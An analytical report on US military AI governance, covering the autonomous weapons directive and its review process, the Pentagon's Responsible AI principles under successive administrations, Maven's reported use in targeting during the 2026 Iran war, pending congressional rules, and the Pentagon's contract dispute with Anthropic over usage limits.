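In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, gives the Phalanx as an example of an exempt weapon. The Navy has used this rapid-fire gun to protect ships since 1980, and a sailor can switch it to automatic when too many missiles arrive at once.

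The directive doesn't apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or anything that isn't a weapon system. The software from the drone example could therefore end up in very different categories:

| Product that uses the software | Probable category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed drone that labels vehicles on an operator's screen | Outside the directive | No |
| Armed drone that homes in on one vehicle an operator picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
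| Armed drone that searches a valley and attacks any tank it finds | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | Autonomous, but defensive | No |
| Headquarters software that turns many drones' labels into a ranked target list | Not a weapon system | No |

If a model mistakes tractors for tanks, any of these products except the gun could lead to a wrongful attack, but senior officials would review only one of them. For the others, the Pentagon relies on a person to catch the mistake.

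The military service that wants a weapon is the first to judge its category, and it also submits the weapon for review. A working group advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when asked. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for more clarity about who makes that decision. The directive does require the Pentagon's acquisition chief to make programmes document why a weapon is exempt, which should leave a record even for weapons that are never reviewed.

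### Two rounds of checks

A weapon that isn't exempt needs approval from three officials before formal development and three before fielding, and any one of them can block it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The third signature comes from the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

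For most programmes, formal development starts only after engineers have reduced the main technical risks and finished a preliminary design, so a company can build and test prototypes before any under secretary reviews them. Fielding is defined broadly enough to include putting a prototype into operational use, so an army can't avoid the second round of review by calling its new weapon an experiment.

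The 2023 directive lists seven things to verify in each round. Many were already in the original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding | In the 2012 review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | Controls, training and doctrine have demonstrably allowed it | Yes |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks | No separate check | Time only |
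| Bystanders | Design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate check | No |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards work; someone monitors changes in data inputs, environment and use | Yes, except for monitoring |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests | Test results; proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon | Yes, except for reprogramming |
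| Operators | No separate check | Adequate training; controls they can understand and switch off | Yes |
| AI principles | Plans to ensure consistency | Deployment and use "will be consistent" | No |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review | Yes |

Approval covers only the weapon the officials reviewed. If its algorithms, targets or surroundings later change substantially, it must go through both rounds of review again. A weapon approved for hunting tanks in a desert might need a new review before it is used in a snowy forest.

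The directive's check on the principles is weaker than the checks listed beside it. Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers need evidence that operators can exercise human judgment and that engineers can reprogram the weapon. Reviewers must also verify that its use "will be consistent" with the principles, but this is a prediction, and the directive doesn't specify what evidence they need for it.

### What came from the principles

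The 2012 directive already required appropriate human judgment, realistic testing and clear procedures for switching functions off. These requirements closely resemble the later principles "responsible", "reliable" and "governable". The Defense Innovation Board built on existing Pentagon policy, so the directive probably had some influence on the principles.

The 2023 version did add text based on the principles. It quotes all five in full, makes consistency with them part of both rounds of the senior review, and requires commanders to follow them when they use AI in weapons. It also adds a requirement that designers use technology and data that the relevant staff can inspect, audit and explain, which is very close to the "traceable" principle. Unlike the senior review, this requirement also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, so it may affect more purchases.

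The 2012 directive had no real counterpart to the "equitable" principle, and the 2023 version includes it only in the quoted list of principles. The 2023 version also told two offices to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles. Without such requirements, a reviewer who doubts a weapon's training data has no agreed threshold to cite.

Horowitz called the update "not a major policy change" when the Pentagon released it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Outside experts told Breaking Defense soon afterwards that the new version mainly turned a vague process into one that programme offices could follow. Horowitz later described the review as a simple checklist of existing rules. That description fits most of the list, but the checks on bystanders and monitoring were new to the review, whether or not they came from the principles.

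### Waivers

When there is an urgent military need, the vice chairman or one of the three under secretaries can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense, who decides alone, to waive the senior review. The 2012 directive excluded the legal review from any waiver, but the 2023 text omits this exclusion.

The change may not matter much in practice, because another part of the 2023 directive requires the services to carry out legal reviews, and a waiver can't suspend the law of war. Similarly, a waiver removes the duty to verify that a weapon is consistent with the principles, but not the general rule that it must be. A service could then field the weapon on its own assurance that it complies.

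Congress has since required the Secretary to report each waiver to the defence committees within 30 days, with the reason for it, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The requirement is in *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the defence authorisation act for 2026. The section also orders the Pentagon to list waivers of legal reviews in its yearly report on autonomous weapons, so someone in Congress had probably noticed the missing exception.

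### How many weapons has the Pentagon reviewed?

The last public figure dates from March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, when a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

Since then officials have declined to give figures. In August 2023 a senior official told DefenseScoop that "we have started that process" and that the Pentagon was putting the new version's rigour into practice, but that the details were classified. A spokesperson would not discuss any particular weapon or explain the refusal. In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) also reported getting no answer when he asked whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. In March 2026,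 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) noted that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing such weapons.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. An enemy who learns that a certain drone can attack without a radio link will stop relying on jamming to defeat it. But a yearly count of approvals and refusals that didn't name the systems would reveal much less, and would still show whether reviewers ever refuse one.

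*Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, part of the U.S. defence authorisation act for 2025, requires the Pentagon to send Congress's defence committees a yearly list of the weapons that senior officials have approved, refused, exempted by waiver or still have under review. The first report was due by 31 December 2025 and had to cover all relevant earlier periods, and the next is due at the end of this month. The reports must be unclassified, apart from an optional annex, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish them. No copy appears to be public, so it isn't clear whether the Pentagon delivered the first one on time.

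The zero from 2019 has an innocent explanation. Most military AI helped people analyse information, and US autonomous weapons were mainly defensive systems like the Phalanx. Even in November 2023, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy pilot, told Bajak that "there's no AI running around on its own" in the Pentagon.

It would be more surprising if the number were still zero today. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the Pentagon set up a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, then requested roughly $54 billion for the group in fiscal 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems is due to begin operating by October 2027. Most of the money will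 probably buy systems that don't select their own targets, but even a small share spent on systems that do would give the reviewers a lot of work.

### Could the review have worked before anyone had to refuse?

A lack of refusals would not prove that the review is a formality, because the first round comes before formal development, when changing a design is still fairly cheap. Programme offices can consult the working group even earlier. Horowitz told DefenseScoop in 2023 that "there are lots of conversations that are always going on about different systems".

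For example, an office might plan a drone that attacks any tank in a valley, and the working group might advise that it needs two rounds of senior approval. If the office then has an operator confirm each tank, the drone becomes semi-autonomous and exempt from that approval. The directive would have changed the weapon even though no system had been refused.

The best evidence that the 2012 directive discouraged work on autonomous weapons is Horowitz's complaint that many people inside the Pentagon wrongly believed it banned them. He writes that such myths create "imaginary — and then real — barriers" to developing these weapons. If he is right, some offices avoided autonomy because they feared the rule. He had an interest in correcting the myths, but he also had a better view of the process than almost anyone else who has written about it publicly.

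This only partly supports the claim about early effects. The offices he describes were reacting to a ban that didn't exist, not improving a design to pass a review. Their misunderstanding also dates from the 2012 directive, before there were any AI principles. Horowitz argues that the reviewers ask only for what any weapon should already be able to do. If so, a competent office would need to change little to pass.

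The operator's extra step in the example would not be an effect of the principles either, because the definition of an autonomous weapon predates them. If the principles had an effect, the office might, for instance, add logging because a reviewer asked how anyone could audit the drone's choices, or collect new training data because the first set came from one desert.

Someone with a security clearance could test whether the review changes designs. Offices are supposed to have recorded why each exempt weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. An auditor could compare those records, and any advice from the working group, with earlier versions of the design. If the annual reports listed a weapon as "under review" for two years before approval, that would hint that officials had asked for changes. So far there is no public example of a design that changed because of the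 review, and its supporters can't fairly count unseen changes as a success.

### An overdue revision

According to Crowell, NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. The deadline was 3 September. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described the update as pending in late July. There was no public notice of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text apparently remains in force. The Secretary must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days but need not tell the public, so the Pentagon may have a new version that it hasn't released.

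The memorandum's stated aim is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon in June to warn against an update that shortened testing or weakened human judgment. Horowitz said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he was less concerned, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He suggested that Congress could write human judgment about the use of force into law. A Senate bill would do this and codify the review.

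A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The phrase "in the loop" doesn't appear in the 2023 text, and Horowitz says his office left it out on purpose. The directive requires human judgment about the use of force, which a commander can exercise by sending an autonomous weapon on a mission and letting it pick the targets. People who rely on the official's statement will think the current rule is stricter than it is, and they may not notice if a new version weakens it.

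### Maven

The Pentagon isn't publicly known to use frontier AI models (the most advanced general-purpose models) in autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Such models have reached the battlefield in decision-support systems, which propose targets or plans but leave the formal decision to a person.

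Maven is the most important of these. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to help analysts who had more drone video than they could watch. The current version, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines intelligence from many sources to help staff find and choose targets. CSIS reports that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a programme of record in March 2026. The Army and the Marine Corps have their own contracts or licences for it, and NATO has bought a version.

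Maven doesn't need the senior review under either reading of the directive. If it isn't a weapon system, the directive doesn't apply to it. If it counts as part of one, it is semi-autonomous as long as people select the targets, so no under secretary has to sign off. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly allows software to identify and prioritise targets. Under this second reading, the rules on testing and auditable data sources would still apply.

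The 2020 principles apply to the software because they cover all of the Pentagon's AI. But before soldiers use it, no named official has to confirm that anyone has followed the principles.

The war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). NOTUS says that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, reportedly helped organise the attacks. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits in its contract.

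A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but people could have had longer to decide on each one, because many work at once and they had probably prepared a large share of the targets before the war. If 50 teams had divided the list equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target. The Pentagon hasn't said how long its staff spent on each target, and without that figure outsiders can't tell whether the level of human judgment was "appropriate".

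In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said that planners used to ask software how to attack a target, and now also ask it which targets to attack, which weapons to use and how to combine them. Normally many planners with different expertise work on such a plan and catch each other's mistakes. When software does the work, Clark thinks it is almost impossible to understand how it reached its answer.

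### The school in Minab

In the first days of the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. Newsweek reports that it killed about 120 children. NOTUS describes the strike as a mistake and says the United States had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data.

Outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI were to blame, according to press reports that cite American officials. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, as The Next Web reported that month. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

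These accounts don't necessarily contradict each other. If somebody recorded the building as a military site years ago and nobody corrected this, the software could have worked as designed and still put a school on a target list. A person could then have approved the strike in good faith.

The AI may also have made no difference. In 1999, without any AI involved, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners misidentified the building and databases failed to show where the embassy was. Software like Maven could make this problem worse by using a wrong entry faster and giving people less reason to question it, or it could help by comparing the entry with recent images. It is not known whether either happened in Minab.

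The reported causes would fall under different principles:

| Reported cause | Principle | What would show whether anyone applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated intelligence | Traceable | Source and date of the entry for the building, and whether staff could see them |
| Ignored warnings | Responsible | Who received the warnings, and who approved the strike |
| Over-reliance on AI | Responsible and reliable | Tests of how often staff accept a wrong suggestion when working at wartime speed |

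The "traceable" principle seems the most relevant if the press reports are right, because it calls for auditable data sources and staff who understand the system they use. But there is no public record that anyone applied it, or any other principle, to this strike or to Maven before the war. The Pentagon may have such records, and its investigation may depend on them.

Directive 3000.09 requires officials to verify, before a reviewed weapon goes into use, that someone will monitor changes in its data inputs that could contribute to a failure. The reported problem, an old label on a building that has become a school, arguably fits this description. But the rule applies to an autonomous drone with an outdated map, not to a headquarters that uses the same map to choose where to send a missile.

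### Closing the gap

CSIS proposes to define an autonomous weapon as any "agent", including software at a headquarters, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would matter for future systems that direct fleets of drones. It would not have brought Maven under the senior review if people did approve each target in Iran, because the test would still be whether a person intervenes.

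The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for Maven and other AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Clark said this would be a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told the same magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but he worried that Congress would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improved.

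Sending every version of such software to three senior officials would probably not work. Companies update it far more often than they redesign a missile, and the officials would either hold up useful corrections or start signing without reading. A narrower rule might do more good by requiring that staff see the age and source of the information behind each proposed target, and that an independent tester measure how often staff catch a planted mistake. Both requirements would follow from the existing principles, without anyone having to decide whether the software is a weapon.

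## Did the US principles survive a change of government?

The five American principles have survived two changes of president, at least on paper. Esper adopted them in Donald Trump's first term, and Hicks reaffirmed them under Joe Biden. Since Trump returned in January 2025, his administration has weakened the principles without publicly repealing them. Hegseth has given "Responsible AI" a different meaning, and Trump has replaced the main White House rules on AI in national security.

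### What Hegseth's strategy changed

The AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 was one of three coordinated memoranda that day, according to Holland & Knight. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that it was the third such strategy in four years, and that the Biden administration's 2023 version had also pushed for rapid adoption of commercial models. The new strategy is much more specific about how to speed up adoption. It sets up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader who must demonstrate progress every month.

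Hegseth dealt with Responsible AI in one paragraph of the Department of War memo, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It requires AI models to be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and of supplier policies that limit lawful military uses. He gave CDAO 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a primary procurement criterion, and he ordered that contracts include the "any lawful use" clause.

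Hegseth called the paragraph a clarification, but it gives an existing term a new meaning. His two conditions concern what a company sells, while the 2020 principles mostly concern what the Pentagon itself does. The drone software could meet both conditions even if it missed half the vehicles in snow and came with no training records.

However, it doesn't contradict the old principles. An army can buy a model without ideological tuning and still test it, log its outputs and keep an off switch. Any conflict would come from the paragraph's last sentence, in which Hegseth orders CDAO to ensure that "all existing AI policy guidance" is in line with the strategy. Unlike the orders on benchmarks and contracts, this one has no deadline, and Hegseth didn't list which documents he meant.

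"Equitable" is probably the most vulnerable of the five principles, because an official could mistake work on unintended bias for the "social ideology" that Hegseth wanted to remove. A vehicle detector that works only in deserts has a bias unrelated to ideology, but a busy manager who sees "bias" in a draft requirement may decide it isn't worth the argument.

The strategy's incentives may matter more than its definitions. CDAO has to measure how quickly the seven projects deploy AI, how often people use it and how it affects missions. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission effect. An office that spends three months auditing its training data will look slow, and it gets no credit for the audit unless the tool performs better in the field. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", presumably meaning the risk that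 AI systems don't behave quite as intended.

### No public repeal

Hegseth's strategy does not name or rescind the 2020 principles. GAO still described them as part of the Pentagon's policy in October 2026, and the public versions of Directive 3000.09 and the operational test manual rely on them. A Department of the Air Force web page still presented Hicks's 2021 memo and the Pathway in March 2026, but this is weak evidence because organisations often forget to remove old pages.

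The Pentagon's dealings with its auditors are better evidence. CDAO was still tracking the Pathway three months after the new strategy, and in October the Pentagon accepted both of GAO's new recommendations on Responsible AI. If its leaders had considered the programme abolished, they could have rejected the recommendations on that ground.

The second Trump administration may have left the principles alone for several reasons. Trump's first administration adopted them, and Hegseth's strategy credits that administration with establishing America's lead in military AI. Repeal would also have attracted hostile headlines and required rewriting the directive and the manual. Or the leadership may have thought the principles mattered too little to bother repealing them. That last explanation reflects worst on the principles, and the public record doesn't rule it out.

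Defense One pointed out that Hegseth's strategy doesn't withdraw the earlier policy on human control over weapons, so commanders may interpret that policy differently or ignore it. Something similar could happen with the principles as a whole. Programme managers can cite Esper's memo to justify an audit or Hegseth's to skip one, and those who want to skip it have the advantage because Hegseth still runs the department.

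### The four pillars of NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. In the published White House text, Trump complains that previous administrations "imposed undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". The policy itself has four pillars:

| Pillar | Main instructions | Closest 2020 principle |
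|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Remove "unnecessary barriers"; give staff the most advanced models without delay | None |
| Adaptation | Use commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers, suited to its intended use; customise or build it where necessary | None |
| Assurance | AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable; test it rigorously; let no company or enemy disable or alter it without approval | Reliable, governable |
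| Accountability | No censorship, ideological bias, or unauthorised or unlawful surveillance; commanders and agency heads answer for this | Responsible, in part |

The memorandum keeps a fair amount of the earlier policy under different names. Its term "controllable" means that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The 2020 principle "governable" was more specific because it included the ability to switch a system off. An office could satisfy the new definition with an off switch, but also with a procedure for reporting faults to the supplier.

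"Steerable" means that people can shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. The 2020 principles had no equivalent, and the requirement would be useful for AI agents, which can drift from their instructions over a long task. The same pillar of NSPM-11 says that suppliers must not be able to block or change a system that troops depend on, so control here partly means the government's control over its suppliers. The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

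The accountability pillar of NSPM-11 is narrower than its name suggests. Under it, commanders remain accountable for "these obligations", which concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. The 2020 principle "responsible" covers the development, deployment and use of all the Pentagon's AI. If targeting software put a foreign school on a target list, a commander would still have duties under the law of war and the 2020 principle, but the NSPM-11 pillar would add little to them.

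The bar on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance likewise forbids little that wasn't already forbidden. Its practical effect depends on what surveillance the law allows and who can authorise it. "Traceable" has no counterpart in the four pillars. This omission is unfortunate because much of the evidence about a failure would come from records.

### What went with NSM-25

NSPM-11 also "rescinds and replaces" National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and its associated guidance. Biden signed NSM-25 in October 2024. Like NSPM-11, it told agencies to adopt AI faster, but an accompanying framework set fairly concrete limits. The framework banned some uses, such as removing people from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system under realistic conditions, train its operators and provide for human oversight.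 They also had to keep a yearly inventory of these uses.

NSM-25's framework was stronger than the 2020 principles in that it was easier to check. An auditor could have established whether an agency had an inventory or a risk assessment much more easily than whether it was "responsible". But agencies had less than three months to work on the framework before the change of president. It stayed formally in place for more than 16 months under Trump, though it is unclear how seriously anyone applied it in that time.

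The replacement can be read as a loss of safeguards, because four adjectives and a promise to respect existing law have replaced a list of banned uses and required tasks. NSPM-11 can also be read as a partial return to caution. In January Hegseth had listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. Five months later the President called for "rigorous" testing, for systems that keep working outside their intended conditions, and for commanders to answer for at least some of the results.

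These readings differ mainly in what they compare NSPM-11 with. It is weaker than NSM-25 but more careful than the January strategy.

The comparison with NSM-25 could still change, because NSPM-11 left the details to other documents. The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, had 90 days to issue a policy governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. They were to keep it as consistent as appropriate with the budget office's rules for civilian agencies, which require testing, impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact uses. If the new policy includes these requirements, it will restore much of what NSM-25 required. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether they met it. NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex, so some of the safeguards, or exceptions to them, may be secret.

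### If a memo can undo it, did it bind anyone?

Hegseth redefined Responsible AI in one paragraph, and Trump rescinded NSM-25 in one sentence. A sceptic can conclude that a policy a new leader can undo so easily never bound anybody.

This argument is a good one about future leaders, and contractors and allies should not have relied on Esper's memo to predict what the Pentagon would do in 2026. But the memo could still have affected staff while their leaders supported it. A Secretary could also change the Pentagon's travel rules by memo, and staff have to follow those rules until then. Whatever Hegseth signed in 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets had already led one company to explain its bias checks in 2022.

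To show that the principles bound nobody, the sceptic would need evidence that the order to align existing guidance had nothing to undo. One could look for it by comparing the same offices' requirements, contracts and test plans from 2024 and 2026. If the documents required the same records and tests in both years, either the principles had never added anything or the offices had ignored Hegseth. Interviews could probably show which. If the later documents had lost a data audit or a logging requirement, the principles had affected what the offices required. GAO's survey gives the sceptic a little support, because four of the ten offices couldn't identify a requirement that matched the six tenets even before the January strategy.

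Defenders of the principles can draw the opposite conclusion, because busy leaders don't usually attack a policy that has no effect. On this view, if Trump and Hegseth complained about bureaucracy and idealism, something must have been slowing the Pentagon down.

This gives the principles too much credit, though it is plausible. Neither document names a system that the principles delayed. Defense One counts responsible AI among the "blockers" in the January strategy, but Hegseth's list consists of data sharing, authorisations to operate (the security approvals that let software onto a network), test and evaluation, certification, contracting, hiring and other restrictive policies. He mentions responsible AI later, in a paragraph about ideology and suppliers. Most of the listed blockers existed long before 2020. Testing has the clearest link to the principles, but most of it would continue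 without them.

Politicians also attack their predecessors' programmes because it is popular. Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the inference. Suppose leaders would criticise a programme like Responsible AI 80% of the time if it had really delayed systems, and 60% of the time if it hadn't. Somebody who started at even odds and then heard the criticism should believe that the programme had caused delays with a probability of

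0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%.

That is hardly more than the 50% they started with.

The Pentagon may have much better evidence, because its Barrier Removal Board should know what programme offices have asked it to waive. If several offices asked to skip the data card or the evaluation against the five principles, and then fielded their systems months earlier, the principles had been delaying them. If nearly all the requests were about network approvals and hiring, the principles had not been much of a barrier. CDAO's new figures on deployment speed could also help, but a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead because the models have improved and the test office has shrunk over the same period.

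Even proof of a delay would not show that the principles were useful. An investigator would also need to know what the office learned in that time. A two-month delay would be worthwhile if the office discovered that the drone software fails in snow, but not if it only reformatted a worksheet.

The present evidence suggests that the sceptic is right that the principles gave little protection against a change of leadership. Hegseth quickly changed the Pentagon's priorities, staff, test office and measures of success without having to repeal anything. But this alone doesn't show that the principles had no effect before the change of leadership. The defenders' argument from the attacks adds very little either way.

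### Congress tries to make it law

A statute would be much harder for the next Secretary to undo. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly bill that sets defence policy.

The text came mainly from two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, who introduced their own bill on 8 June. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) links their bill to the Pentagon's treatment of AI companies that had insisted on safeguards. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's Republican majority accepted the language into the base text, along with substantial parts of another bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee approved the whole draft by 18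 votes to 9 (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Kelly voted against it because of its $1.15 trillion cost, although it included his AI provisions.

The draft would turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" from policy into law, and it goes some way towards explaining the phrase. In the Arms Control Association's summary, systems would need:

- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data for them to do it
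- a way to intervene or end an operation, and a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets
- compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's own policy

The requirement for records is probably the most valuable. It is more specific than "traceable", which doesn't mention targets. If the law covered the software, investigators of a strike like the one in Minab would have a legal right to expect a record of why the software proposed the building. The Senate Armed Services Committee describes its rules as applying to "autonomous weapon systems and AI capabilities", which might include targeting software at a headquarters, depending on the definitions.

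The manual controls in the Coons-Reed bill closely resemble the "governable" principle. The *RAIDA One Pager* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), a summary of the bill, states that operators must be able to detect unintended behaviour and deactivate any deployed AI system. The bill also sorts systems into two tiers of risk and matches human oversight to the tier, which is more practical than sending every system to the same officials.

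The committee's draft would also write the senior review of autonomous weapons into law, give DOT&E a role in testing the systems it covers, and create a central repository for failures and near misses. It would ban using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports a further ban on using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. This appears much broader than NSPM-11's bar on unlawful surveillance, but the Arms Control Association considers it less specific than some other Democratic senators' proposals.

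The draft still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI and largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons, which may be why Republicans could support it. Their backing suggests that human judgment and the ability to intervene have more political support than the phrase "Responsible AI" does.

Small Wars Journal expected the Senate text, if it survived, to "effectively override" Trump's order to revise Directive 3000.09. This seems a little too strong, because the Pentagon could still rewrite the directive as long as the new version met the law's requirements. The text's effect on waivers is more certain, because the Barrier Removal Board can't waive a statute. But the law would still contain the word "appropriate" and refer to the Pentagon's own policy, which a Secretary can change.

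### Where the bill stands

The committee reported its draft to the full Senate on 15 June as *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). That month, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (Axios, 2026) reported on a separate bipartisan House bill that would also write human oversight into law.

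Progress then slowed. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft, so the full Senate had apparently not yet passed its own version. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong AI rules.

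The House Armed Services Committee released the final 4,110-page text of the FY2027 NDAA on 8 December 2026, and the House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day. The bill isn't law yet. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reports that the House and Senate seemed to differ on how to pass it, because the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded. Smith focuses on space programmes and doesn't establish whether the Senate's AI rules survived the negotiations, so for now it is safest to treat the June text as a proposal.

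The table of contents in the final text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists a section on the "availability of annual reports" and the deputy directors of DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. If the section requires the Pentagon to put the office's reports back online, outsiders will have a better chance of finding out whether testers have evaluated any real system against the principles.

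## What happened when a supplier set limits in its contract?

The Pentagon set the 2020 principles for itself, and nobody outside the government can enforce them. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disagreed over two limits that the company had set in its terms. These barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. When Anthropic refused to drop the limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the government to exclude a supplier on security grounds.

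### How a usage policy gets into a contract

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025 through the platforms of other companies that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. A usage policy lists what a customer agrees not to do with a product. The policy for military work was looser than the commercial one. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

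Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, calls the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. So the company would have had to learn of a breach from a partner, an official or a journalist before it could complain, withhold the next version or go to court. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

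The Pentagon accepted these limits for some time. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 CDAO awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same ceiling, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### "Any lawful use"

An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use an AI model for any purpose the law allows. Pentagon officials asked Anthropic for one in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* traces wider tensions between the Pentagon and AI developers over permitted uses to the same months. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then required the clause in every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. It is unclear how many contracts contained it by then.

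The clause removes the supplier's own restrictions and leaves the law as the only limit. A company can still object to an unlawful use, but government lawyers will usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret.

The clause also doesn't cover the Pentagon's own policies. The 2020 principles and Directive 3000.09 are internal rules, so a use could break them and still be lawful. A supplier that had signed an "any lawful use" clause with no other limits would then have no obvious grounds to object.

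Such a clause affects safety limits as well as moral ones. A company might know that its drone software fails in snow and want to forbid its use for targeting in those conditions. Under the clause, the company could put a warning on the model card, but the army would be free to ignore it.

### The breakdown

Amodei negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. From December 2025 to early March 2026 they exchanged emails and draft contract language. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

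Relations worsened after American forces reportedly used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about it. Michael took the question as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software running, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin found it undisputed that, before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei had told it that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

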